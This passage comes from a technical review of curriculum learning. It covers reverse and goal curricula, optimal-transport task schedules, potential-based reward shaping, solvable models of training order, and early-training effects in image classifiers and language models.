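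*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng et al., 2020) points out that the policy an agent learned on earlier tasks affects which samples it gets from later ones. An early habit can therefore keep the agent from ever getting the experience that would correct it, even if its parameters could still change easily. Supervised curricula don't have this problem in the same form.

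Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the corridor idea into an algorithm for robots. The designer has to supply one state in which the task is complete, such as a key already turned in its lock. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Take random actions from the current starting states, in bursts of 50 time steps, and pick 200 of the states that the robot passes through as new starts.
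2. Add 100 starts from earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget them.
3. Train the policy from these 300 starts.
4. Keep the starts from which the agent succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and use them for the next round.

The band runs from 10% to 90% because an agent that always fails or always succeeds gets the same return every time, so training has no differences in return to learn from. The method also assumes that the designer can reset the robot to any state, and that random actions can lead from the goal to every relevant start and back. Resetting is easy in a simulator, but the second assumption rules out tasks with irreversible steps, such as breaking an egg.

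The hardest tests used a simulated arm with seven joints. In one task it had to fit a ring over a peg, and in the other it had to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees, push it forward and turn it back. Agents trained from the full range of starts succeeded about 10% of the time on the ring and 2% on the key, and only when the ring was already on the peg or the key was very close to its final position. With the reverse curriculum, they succeeded from a wide range of distant starts. Choosing starts without the success band still beat ordinary training, but learning was slower. Both groups used the same learning algorithm and the same test, so the difference must come from the starts, although each condition had only five runs.

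In the easiest task, a maze for a sliding point, some agents trained without a curriculum, from starts all over the maze, learned to reach the goal from one side only. Florensa and colleagues attribute this to the first batches of data, in which few attempts succeeded and most of the successes could come from the same side. The agent then learned to move in that direction from everywhere. Early successes can therefore mislead an agent even when it trains on the target task from the beginning, and a curriculum that begins with starts all around the goal may prevent this.

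Changing only the starts also keeps early lessons correct, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on where the episode began. A policy that is optimal for one spread of starts is therefore optimal for any other spread over the same states. In the corridor, moving right is still correct in the last five steps, wherever the agent starts. Early training can cause mistakes only when the agent applies what it learned to new states.

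A curriculum can move almost continuously from easy starts to the target. In *Curriculum Learning with a Progression Function* (Bassich, Foglino and colleagues, 2020), one number between 0 and 1 controls the difficulty, much as $\lambda$ does in a continuation method. In a maze, 0 puts the agent next to the goal, 1 puts it as far away as possible, and 0.3 puts it at 30% of that distance. The number can rise on a fixed schedule or at a pace that depends on the agent's progress. Reverse curriculum generation moves in small jumps, with a new set of starts each round. It discards starts the agent has mastered, except those it replays, which breaks Bengio and colleagues' rule that no example's weight may fall. Florensa and colleagues also don't require the last round to match the target starts. A run may therefore include no training on the target task, so a habit that remains at the end hasn't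 necessarily survived such training.

### Goals that the agent sometimes reaches

A designer can leave the starts unchanged and vary the goals. The agent then receives the goal as an input, such as a pair of coordinates, and has to learn one policy for all goals. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the same band of difficulty for goals, so the agent should train on those it currently reaches between 10% and 90% of the time.

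Goal GAN finds such goals with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One network generates goals, and the other learns to classify whether a goal lies in the band. After each round of training, the algorithm labels the goals the agent has just attempted according to its success on them, then updates both networks. Two thirds of the next round's goals come from the generator and one third from earlier rounds. The method needs no map of the environment.

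In a maze with several branching paths, Goal GAN raised the average success over all reachable goals from 1.4% in the first round to 53% in the tenth and 98% in the hundredth. It also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk to any point in an open area or a U-shaped maze. The ant learned more slowly when goals were drawn from everywhere, because most attempts then went to goals that were out of reach. Only about 20% of the generator's goals in the maze were of intermediate difficulty at any time, but results were close to those of a far less efficient method that checked every goal first.

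A goal curriculum of this kind need not leave behind a preference for nearby goals, because the agent is rewarded for reaching whichever goal it receives, and "go where the input says" works in every stage. But whether the agent learns to use the input depends on how varied the early goals are. In the open area, the goals spread outwards from the ant in a growing ring, so an ant that always walked in the same direction would miss most of them. Episodes end with full reward as soon as the agent touches the goal, so in a narrow corridor, an agent that ignored its input and walked the whole length would reach every goal. Success rates alone can't distinguish that agent from one that heads for its goal and would stop there.

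Goal GAN chooses the next goals based on what the agent can currently do, so it doesn't quite fit the continuation scheme, in which the designer fixes the family of objectives in advance. Two runs that differ in their early luck will train on different goals, and small differences between them could grow. This is a possible source of path dependence that a fixed curriculum doesn't have.

### Moving a distribution of tasks to the target

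Many curricula are short lists of tasks, with no attempt to make the change from one task to the next continuous. Narvekar and colleagues give the example of Quick Chess, a set of games that leads children up to full chess. The first game uses only pawns on a five-by-five board. The second adds the king, which abruptly changes the objective to include keeping the king alive.

Interpolation methods try to avoid such jumps. They describe each task by a few numbers $c$, such as the position of the goal, and move a probability distribution $p(c)$ over tasks from an easy one to the target distribution $\mu(c)$. If $J(\pi, c)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ on task $c$, the objective at each stage is

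$$J(\pi,p) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\left[J(\pi,c)\right]$$

Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues note in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that such interpolations can be formally linked to continuation methods. Their earlier method, self-paced reinforcement learning, chooses the task distribution closest to the target distribution while keeping the agent's average return at or above $\delta$. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each task and ignores how similar the tasks are.

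The corridor shows why that matters. Suppose that nearly all episodes start one step from the end at first, and ten steps from it in the target task. In both cases, every other start has a probability of one in a million. Halfway along the KL path, the probability of each start is proportional to $\sqrt{p(c)\,\mu(c)}$. About half the episodes then start one step from the end, about half start ten steps away, and only 0.4% start in between. An agent that has mastered the last step would still need 512 tries on average for its first success from the far end. This flaw doesn't appear with bell-shaped distributions, because the halfway point between two of them is another bell curve located between them. Earlier experiments had mostly used bell-shaped or uniform targets.

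The requirement on the average return has a similar weakness. If $\delta$ is 0.5, a mixture of tasks the agent always solves and tasks it never solves will satisfy it.

Klink and colleagues therefore measure distance by optimal transport. Picture each distribution as a heap of sand. The Wasserstein distance $\mathcal{W}_2$ between two heaps depends on how far someone would have to carry the grains to turn one into the other. Halfway between the easy and the hard starts, all the sand is now in the middle of the corridor. Their method, CURROT, chooses the next distribution by solving

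$$\min_p \mathcal{W}_2(p,\mu) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\ge\delta \text{ for every task in } p, \qquad \mathcal{W}_2(p,q)\le\epsilon$$

where $q$ is the current distribution. Every single task has to meet the standard, and no step can be larger than $\epsilon$. A related method called GRADIENT, from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), fixes the transport path in advance and moves along it whenever the agent's average return is high enough. In GRADIENT the agent's performance sets only the pace, whereas in CURROT it also affects the route.

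The objective changes gradually on both the KL path and the transport path, so both are continuous in the sense that the theory of continuation requires. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a KL step of $\epsilon$ changes the average return of any policy by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. On the transport path, the change is at most $L\,\mathcal{W}_2(p,q)$, where $L$ is the largest difference in return per unit of distance between tasks. The transport path works better because the tasks also change continuously, which takes the agent through the tasks of intermediate difficulty that the KL path can skip.

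A gradual curriculum also needs a sensible measure of distance between tasks. Klink and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid in which the agent had to walk around a long wall to reach its goal. When they measured the distance between two goals by the shortest walk between them, CURROT reached an average return of 0.62 and GRADIENT 0.60. When they used a straight-line distance that also counted the height of the wall, neither method taught the agent to reach the target goals, and CURROT's return was zero in all 20 runs. So the designer has to know a good deal about the task to judge which changes are gradual.

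CURROT reaches the full target distribution only once the agent meets the performance standard $\delta$ on every target task. If the agent never meets it on some tasks, those tasks never enter its training. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on CURROT, lowers $\delta$ over time so that harder tasks can be included. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 extension of CURROT by Köprülü and colleagues that balances learning progress against safety constraints when choosing the next tasks.

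### Adding rewards along the way

Reward shaping, the most direct descendant of Skinner's method, leaves the tasks unchanged and rewards the agent for progress. This can easily change which behavior is best. Suppose that a wrong choice in the corridor moves the agent back one step instead of ending the attempt, and that the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every step forward. With a discount of 0.99, stepping forward and back forever earns a return of about 5, compared with about 1.9 for walking straight to the end.

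Ng, Harada and Russell found a general remedy in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each situation is, and whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

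If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. In the corridor, with a potential of −0.1 times the distance to the end, a step back would lower the total reward by about as much as a step forward raises it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any extra reward not of this form changes the best policy in some environments.

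Because of this cancellation, shaping shifts the objective by the same amount for every policy, leaving its peaks, dips and slopes unchanged. Potential-based shaping therefore doesn't smooth the objective, and it isn't an easy stage that the designer has to remove later. It does change how quickly some agents can find the slope. An agent that judges an action only by the total return that followed gains little, because all failed tries from the same point add up to the same total. An agent that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is can learn from a single step forward, since that step is rewarded immediately.

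Penalising the agent at each step for its distance from the goal looks similar but doesn't have this form, because it penalises being far away, not moving further away. When Florensa and colleagues gave the ant such a penalty, it learned to stand still. The same penalty worked perfectly in a simpler task, where the best policy was to go straight to the goal. For the robot arm, Florensa and colleagues found that adding a distance penalty to the reverse curriculum made little difference on the ring task but considerably worsened results on the key task.

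Rewards that do change the best policy can still be useful if they fade. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, studied objectives of the form

$$L(\theta) = J(\theta) + \lambda\,J_{\text{int}}(\theta)$$

where $J_{\text{int}}$ is a bonus for exploring, such as visiting many different positions. They ask for two properties. $L$ should have a single peak, and the policy at that peak should earn nearly the best possible true return. In the landscape with two valleys, where the best policy earns 71.8 and the false peak 62.2, a large enough weight on the bonus removed the false peak, but larger weights also moved the remaining peak away from the best policy. A bonus for varied positions could satisfy both conditions at once, with a loss of at most 1 in return. But the researchers had to estimate that bonus separately for every parameter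 setting, which wouldn't be feasible on a large problem.

They suggest that harder problems may need a bonus weight $\lambda$ that changes during training. If $\lambda$ falls smoothly to zero, the objective changes continuously until it equals the true return, whereas switching off the bonus all at once would make the objective jump.

### Choosing goals by what they contribute

When a task has many possible subgoals and no obvious scale of difficulty, designers often choose goals by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success on each goal, though other methods use novelty or regret. Choosing by learning progress avoids both mastered and impossible goals. Some versions count declines as well as gains, so that the agent returns to goals it is forgetting. But learning progress gives no guidance among goals the agent has never reached, and it ignores how practice on one goal affects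 success on another.

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, address both gaps. They observe that choosing the goal with the most expected progress is optimal if all goals matter equally, practice on one doesn't affect the others, and practice now doesn't change how fast the agent learns later. A curriculum would be pointless if the last two conditions held. Their method asks a language model, before training starts, which goals are likely to help with which others. The answers form a graph with a strength between 0 and 1 on each link. The priority of goal $m$ is then roughly

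$$S(m) = |\text{recent progress on } m|^{\rho}\,\left[w(m) + \alpha\,D(m)\right]$$

where $w(m)$ is the goal's own importance, $D(m)$ is its predicted benefit to unsolved goals that matter, $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two and $\rho$ sets how strongly progress counts. A second score gives some practice to goals that the agent has never achieved but for which, according to the language model, it should now be ready.

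The test was Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. The researchers wrote 256 goals for it and chose four as targets in separate experiments. After about 1.5 billion steps, the success rates were:

| Target | Full method | Learning progress alone | Target goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 44% | 2% | 0% |
| Collect 64 wood | 17% | 0% | 0% |
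| Place a furnace | 79% | 0% | 0% |

On the fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the full method learned faster than learning progress alone but finished at a similar level. Training only on the target again ended at zero. In the best run on the wood target, the agent first practised collecting smaller amounts and moved on to 64 as those became reliable.

The comparison with learning progress is less impressive than it looks. With all the weight on one target, the learning-progress method had no way to value any other goal, so it practiced all goals evenly until it detected progress on the target. Results also varied a lot among the five runs per condition. But the zeros for training on the target alone are strong evidence that practicing the easy goals achieved something that direct practice couldn't in the same time. Shuffling the goal labels in the graph removed only part of the benefit,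 and in the shuffled runs that succeeded on the dungeon and the furnace, a real prerequisite had received a high value by chance.

When all 256 goals counted equally, the full method was only somewhat faster than learning progress alone, and the two ended with equal performance. Its advantage lasted only for agents designed to keep early skills intact, which could use behaviour learned for one goal as a subroutine while pursuing another. These agents reached an average success rate of 31.3% with the full method, compared with 25.5% with learning progress alone.

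Pappalardo and colleagues also describe work by Ryu and colleagues in 2025 and Heravi and colleagues in 2026 that uses language models to break a hard target into a sequence of subtasks. The sequence lists what the agent needs to learn first, but not what it might have to unlearn. The graph in the Craftax experiments has the same limitation because its links represent only benefits. If practice on one goal made another harder to learn, as "right" did at the sixth step of the corridor, the predicted value $D(m)$ would not reflect it.

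## Solvable models and supervised experiments on training order

In supervised learning, an experimenter can train two learners on the same examples in different orders for the same number of steps, so any consistent difference between them comes from the order alone. Such a controlled comparison is rarely possible in reinforcement learning, because an agent's early habits affect the data it collects later. Supervised experiments are therefore well suited to testing whether training order changes the final model or only how quickly the learner reaches it.

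### Why a convex learner forgets

A few models are simple enough to solve exactly. In *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) studied a single-layer network (the student) that learns to reproduce the yes-or-no answers of another network (the teacher). Only half of the inputs affect the teacher's answers. The irrelevant inputs are absent from the easy examples and at full strength in the hard ones. When there are very many inputs, random fluctuations average out, so a few equations predict the student's accuracy throughout training.

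If the student sees each example only once, easy-first order is usually best, but it mainly speeds up learning and improves final accuracy only slightly. The benefit also depends on the training settings, and a student that starts with large weights can do better with the hard examples first. Saglietti and colleagues regard this as a sign of poorly chosen settings.

In a second version of the model, the student trains on the easy examples until its loss stops falling, then does the same with the hard ones. The easy stage has no effect on the final student. The loss is convex, with a single minimum, so training on the hard examples ends at the same point wherever it starts.

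The forgetting is also fast. Suppose that two students with different histories now train on the same data, in small steps and without noise. If the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $h$ in every direction, the distance between their parameters shrinks exponentially:

$$\|\theta_a(t)-\theta_b(t)\| \le e^{-ht}\,\|\theta_a(0)-\theta_b(0)\|$$

When the loss is convex, the easy stage can leave a trace only if training stops early or if the loss is flat in some direction at its minimum.

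Saglietti and colleagues then gave the student a memory by adding a penalty to the loss in the second stage:

$$L_{\text{hard}}(w) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|w-w_{\text{easy}}\|^2$$

Here $w_{\text{easy}}$ stands for the weights at the end of the easy stage, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the tie. The penalty acts like a spring attached to the early solution. There is still only one minimum, but its position now depends on the easy stage. The same tie would give the mouse from the earlier sections a permanent leaning towards the corner. If the cheese and the corner are unrelated in a share $p$ of the target mazes, the leaning settles at

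$$c = \frac{\kappa}{2p+\kappa}\;c_{\text{easy}}$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, the mouse keeps 9% of its early leaning when $p = 0.5$ and 99.8% when $p = 0.0001$.

When Saglietti and colleagues set the strength of the tie to maximize test accuracy, easy-first training beat training on all the data at once, especially when few of the inputs mattered. But hard-first training nearly always beat training on the mixed data too, so much of the benefit must come from separating the clean examples from the cluttered ones, which gives the student information that a mixed dataset lacks.

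### Gains without local minima

Two of the experiments by Bengio and colleagues also used convex problems, where escaping a local minimum can't explain a gain. In the first, a linear support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary between two classes, learned from 50 points in two overlapping clouds. Its error averaged 17.1% over 50 runs when it trained on ordinary points, and 16.3% when it trained only on easy points, those on the correct side of the best possible boundary. Even that boundary misclassifies 15.9% of points because the clouds overlap, so leaving out the hard points removed about two thirds of the avoidable error.

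Bengio and colleagues point out that this isn't yet a curriculum, because the method never reintroduces the hard examples. It also requires knowing the best boundary in advance. It does show that hard examples can be misleading, and that removing them moves the minimum itself closer to the right answer.

The second experiment used a real curriculum to train a perceptron, a single-layer classifier, on 200 examples, once each. Some examples had irrelevant inputs set to zero. Across 500 repetitions, the perceptron made fewer errors on new data when it started with the examples that had the fewest nonzero irrelevant inputs. Because training lasted only 200 updates, this is evidence that the curriculum sped up learning, but not that it changed what the perceptron would eventually learn. Saglietti and colleagues based their solvable model on this experiment.

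The shapes task is better evidence for local minima. Networks did best on it when they spent half their training on the easy shapes. Bengio and colleagues chose the training settings to suit the networks without a curriculum, which makes the result more convincing. A control network trained on both sets mixed together did about as well as one that switched away from the easy shapes after 16 passes, so extra data seems to explain only part of the gain. Training only on the easy shapes gave poor results.

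Bengio and colleagues also trained a small language model on 631 million five-word windows from Wikipedia. Training began with windows containing only the 5,000 most common words, and the vocabulary grew by 5,000 with each pass until it reached 20,000. The model had to rank the correct last word highly among all the candidates. The average logarithm of that word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it. The gap was still growing when training ended, so the result doesn't show whether the curriculum led to a better model or just reached the same quality sooner.

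### Problems with several solutions

On non-convex problems, the order of examples can change which solution the learner reaches. The strongest proofs of this concern parity. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each of which is +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of $k$ of them. The learner isn't told which ones. If every number is equally likely to be +1 or −1, no single number is correlated with the answer, so the gradient contains almost no information about which numbers matter.

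Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, made the easy examples mostly +1s. If the numbers have an average value of $\mu$, the covariance between a relevant number and the answer is

$$\mu^{k-1}-\mu^{k+1}$$

and for an irrelevant number it is zero. Take a parity of five numbers out of 100, with $\mu = 0.98$, so that an easy example contains one −1 on average. Each of the five relevant numbers then has a correlation of about 0.43 with the answer, and the other 95 have none.

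Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained on the easy examples first can learn a parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to $d$. If easy examples make up less than about $1/d^4$ of the data, any fully connected network of similar size trained on the unsorted mix needs at least on the order of $d^2$ steps. The lower bound assumes noisy gradients and a parity of at least six numbers, while the curriculum result assumes that the layers are trained one at a time. Earlier proofs had relied on a single gradient step with a very large learning rate.

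The theorem is only about speed, but the experiments also tested how much data each kind of training needed. Abbe and colleagues gave both kinds the same limited dataset and continued until the training loss was below 0.01. When one example in a hundred was easy, easy-first training learned every parity they tried from 100,000 examples, whereas ordinary training needed more data as $k$ increased. At some dataset sizes, then, both networks fitted their training data but only the easy-first network predicted new answers well, presumably because the other had memorised its examples.

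The same experiments show limits to the method. When half of the data were easy, starting with the easy half slowed learning. When the target was a sum of two products on separate sets of numbers, the easy stage mostly helped the network learn the shorter product.

A different solvable model shows how an easy stage can lead to a worse solution. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) uses data that form four clouds at the ends of a cross, in a space with many other, irrelevant dimensions. Opposite clouds belong to the same class. A two-layer network needs at least one hidden unit for each cloud, so four units are just enough. If two units start out drawn to the same cloud, the network can get stuck with another cloud uncovered.

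The easy examples had clouds up to three times as far from the centre, which makes the signal stronger. At moderate noise levels, starting with these examples led to better coverage of the clouds than training on the same examples in random order. At low noise levels, coverage was slightly worse. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues explain that some early noise helps units escape from a bad starting position, while a strong early signal commits them to the nearest minimum. The easy stage still speeds up learning at low noise levels, but it can also prevent units from recovering from a bad start.

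Adding hidden units reduces both the danger and the benefit, because a network with many spare units covers all four clouds anyway. In tests on clothing images with added noise, the advantage of easy-first training grew until the network's layers were about 100 units wide, then shrank. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues conjecture that this is why curricula help large networks so little. They don't settle why some very large language models seem to benefit, but suggest that even these may not be large relative to the difficulty of their task.

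### Large tests on image classifiers

Work by Daphna Weinshall and others sustained interest in curricula for image recognition. She and her colleagues proved that easy examples speed up learning on some convex problems, and in 2019 Hacohen and Weinshall reported that easy-first training did better than hard-first training. Saglietti and colleagues describe the gains in such experiments as usually modest.

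Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested the idea much more broadly, with over 25,000 models. They scored each image by how often networks trained without it classified it correctly. They combined 180 schedules for enlarging the training set with three orders (easy first, hard first and random), and trained three networks on each combination.

Many of these schedules beat the average network trained normally. But the best of 540 attempts will beat that average by luck alone, so Wu and colleagues also trained 540 ordinary networks and picked the best from comparable groups. No order did significantly better than these ordinary networks. Random order did as well as easy-first, so any small benefit came from growing the training set, not from ordering the images by difficulty.

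One reason may be that networks already learn easy images first. When Wu and colleagues trained many different networks without a curriculum, similar architectures learned the images in similar orders. An easy-first schedule hardly changed that order, but a hard-first schedule did change it.

Easy-first training made no difference over 100 passes through the data, but it helped over five passes and helped more over one, which fits the speed hypothesis. It also helped when 20% to 80% of the images had scrambled labels. At 20% and 60%, the best schedules never used the wrongly labelled images, so the benefit came from cleaning the data, much as in the support vector machine experiment.

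These results are strong evidence that sorting a fixed set of images by difficulty rarely changes final accuracy. The final networks may still differ, because two networks can be equally accurate on ordinary images while relying on different features.

### Early data that leave a mark

Other experiments from the same period found that early training can do lasting damage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, drew on evidence that an uncorrected eye problem early in life can permanently impair vision in kittens and children. They trained an image classifier on pictures blurred by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained it on clear pictures for another 160 passes, as many as an undamaged network received in total.

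If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors. A blur of 40 passes did the most harm when it started around the 30th pass, during the period of fastest learning, and little or no harm late in training. The effect also appeared with a constant learning rate, so a learning rate that had become too small for relearning can't be the whole explanation.

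Networks first trained on upside-down pictures or scrambled labels recovered fully. Even replacing the pictures with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that noise conveys nothing about real images, whereas blur trains the network as if fine detail did not exist. They also estimated the strength of connections in each layer and found that removing the blur late barely changed the pattern of strengths.

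The recovery from scrambled labels is relevant to learned goals. Scrambling changes which answer the network should give for each kind of picture, but not the edges and textures it needs to detect. A wrong goal could be similarly easy to replace if it also depends mainly on how a system uses features it already has. This is only an analogy, since a classifier doesn't pursue goals.

Blurring the images changes the data, so it is not smoothing in the theorists' sense. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, tested a claim that starting with blurred images helps networks recognise faces, as poor early eyesight supposedly helps babies. They found no advantage when they used a method they considered fairer.

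Measuring only accuracy can also miss most of a lasting effect. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), a network received input through two pathways, one of them blurred at first. Long after the blur was removed, the network still made little use of that pathway. Its accuracy fell much less than its use of the pathway did, because it could manage with the other one.

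The early data don't have to be defective or easy. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks to convergence on a random half of an image dataset, then on all of it. They compared these "warm-started" networks with others trained on the full dataset from new random weights. Both kinds reached the same accuracy on the training images, but not on new ones:

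| Model and training method | New random weights | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18-layer network, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Logistic regression has a convex loss, and Ash and Adams found that warm starts did not significantly harm it, as the solvable model would predict. For the deep network, a few passes over the first half of the data were enough to lower the final accuracy. A similar effect in reinforcement learning is called primacy bias.

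This seems to conflict with the finding of Wu and colleagues that gradually adding training examples in random order does no harm. But they compared only the best of many schedules, so poor schedules didn't lower the method's results. Ash and Adams also trained to convergence before adding data, and didn't use altered copies of the images or a changing learning rate, which are both common ways to improve accuracy.

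Some settings did remove the damage, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights were only weakly correlated with those from the first stage. A faster remedy was to shrink all the weights towards zero before the second stage and add a little random noise. Shrinking largely preserves the network's answers but makes them less confident. The damage is therefore reversible, though ordinary further training didn't reverse it.

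These image experiments all used networks that are small by 2026 standards. They show that early data can have lasting effects, but not how large those effects are in current systems.

### Easy cues and starved gradients

An early lesson can also persist because it leaves too little error to drive further learning. Neural networks tend to rely on simple patterns over complex ones, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment that trained a network on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each enough on its own to classify every example. Scrambling the simple feature after training reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 249 complex features had no effect.

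Part of the explanation is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). With the usual loss for classification, each example pulls on the weights with a strength of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $m$, the margin, measures how confidently the network gives the correct answer. The pull is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.0067 when the margin is 5. Once an easy cue has raised the margin to 5, the examples pull 75 times less strongly towards learning a second cue.

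*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with two sets of points on a plane. When a slight shift of the points let a straight line separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal direction. Longer training and several standard changes to the network and the training method didn't help.

Starvation suppresses a harder cue as long as the easy one works, but examples in which the easy cue is wrong still pull strongly on the weights. Suppose a network has a weight of 5 on the easy cue and 0 on the true one, and the easy cue is wrong in a share $p$ of the new examples. Each misleading example has a margin of −5 and a pull of 0.993, about 148 times that of an ordinary example. But if ordinary examples outnumber misleading ones by more than 148 to 1, the combined pull on the easy cue's weight is still upward, so training increases that weight at first. In this two-weight model, the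 true cue eventually outweighs the easy one, after a time proportional to $1/p$.

Networks can learn to prefer easy cues even when they train on the full dataset without an easy stage. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains this preference by treating learning as compression, which means minimizing the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the data given the rule. Suppose a complex rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut, but saves 10 bits on each example the shortcut gets wrong. The complex rule then gives a shorter total description once there are more than 1,000 such examples. That takes a dataset of about 10,000 examples if the shortcut fails one time in ten, and about a million if it fails one time in a thousand.

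Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark moved from shortcuts to complex features in the order the theory predicts. An ideal compressor processes all its data together, so their order doesn't affect the result. On this account, a shortcut survives when there is too little evidence against it, whether or not the learner encountered it first.

Order could still matter if early training makes the shortcut harder to remove. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) hypothesizes that networks trained to a very small loss have a stronger simplicity bias and are harder to retrain on new tasks. If so, it may be better to end an easy stage before the loss gets that small.

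### Training order in language models

Language models are well suited to studying the effects of training order because developers usually train them on each text only once. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the text by the age at which people typically learn its words, by word frequency, or by the variety of its verbs. The largest models used only the random and verb-variety orders.

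The models went through the same sequence of phases under every training order, as judged from 14 statistics of their weights. The order mainly changed how long each phase lasted. In the smaller models, random order gave noisier gradients and more signs of instability late in training, but these differences had narrowed at 410 million parameters. Reversing the verb order in a small model removed much of that order's advantage in accuracy.

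The result suggests that training order affects how quickly the model learns more than the final outcome, but the phases are a coarse measure and could miss differences in behaviour. The sorted runs also ended on the highest-scoring text and never returned to the full mixture, so a difference at the end could reflect the latest data as much as the earliest. Sorting also changed the subject matter, since the low-scoring text included a lot of computer code.

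*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tests the choice of data separately from their order. The researchers chose three curriculum runs because their performance peaked partway through training and then fell. They retrained models on the data each run had used up to its peak, but in shuffled order. These models beat ones trained on a random sample of the full dataset, so leaving out the most difficult text helped. The original runs did better still at their peaks, which suggests that order mattered as well. But choosing runs for their early peaks favours the ordered versions, and the later fall shows that the gain didn't last in those runs.

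The largest reported gains come from small datasets. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorts texts by their estimated influence on training. It reports improvements over random order of up to 12.4 percentage points for one type of model and 4.6 for another, the best results among several settings. Handcrafted curricula had done less well in similar experiments.

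For models that have already been pretrained, the best order varies with the task. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on three kinds of problem, with the same amount of training for each order:

| Task | Easy first | Easy first, half replaced by random examples | Random order |
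|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Ding and Ye attribute the differences to what happens to easy problems while the model practises hard ones. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on problems of difficulty $i$. A small step of size $\eta$ on problems of difficulty $j$ changes the loss on difficulty $i$ by about

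$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta\; g_i\cdot g_j$$

Dividing by the change from practising level $i$ itself gives what they call relative transfer:

$$\text{Re}(i,j)=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{g_i\cdot g_i}$$

A value of 1 means practice at level $j$ helps with level $i$ as much as direct practice would, and a negative value means it harms performance at level $i$. In Sudoku, practice on the hardest puzzles continued to improve performance on the easier ones. In mathematics and programming, this transfer was much weaker, so a final stage of only hard problems did little to maintain the earlier skills. When Ding and Ye adjusted the mix during training to replay the levels that received the least transfer, accuracy rose to 23.1% on Sudoku, 42.8% on mathematics and 61.9% on programming.

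## Early strategies that block or vanish in reinforcement-learning agents

The experiments on training order all fixed the data in advance, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's early habits affect the data it learns from later. Suppose that an agent chooses the better of two actions with a probability $p$ of only 0.1%, and that a single logistic parameter sets this probability. If a supervised learner made the same mistake, each labelled example would pull on the parameter with a strength of $1-p$, or 0.999. The reinforcement learner's average pull is

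$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the two actions. If $\Delta$ is 1, the pull is about 0.001. A confident mistake therefore gets the strongest correction in supervised learning and almost the weakest in reinforcement learning.

Many agents also learn from their own predictions. Such an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from action $a$ in situation $s$. When the action brings a reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, the agent moves the estimate towards

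$$r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The target contains another of the agent's own estimates, so one early error can feed the next.

### Heavy priming and resets

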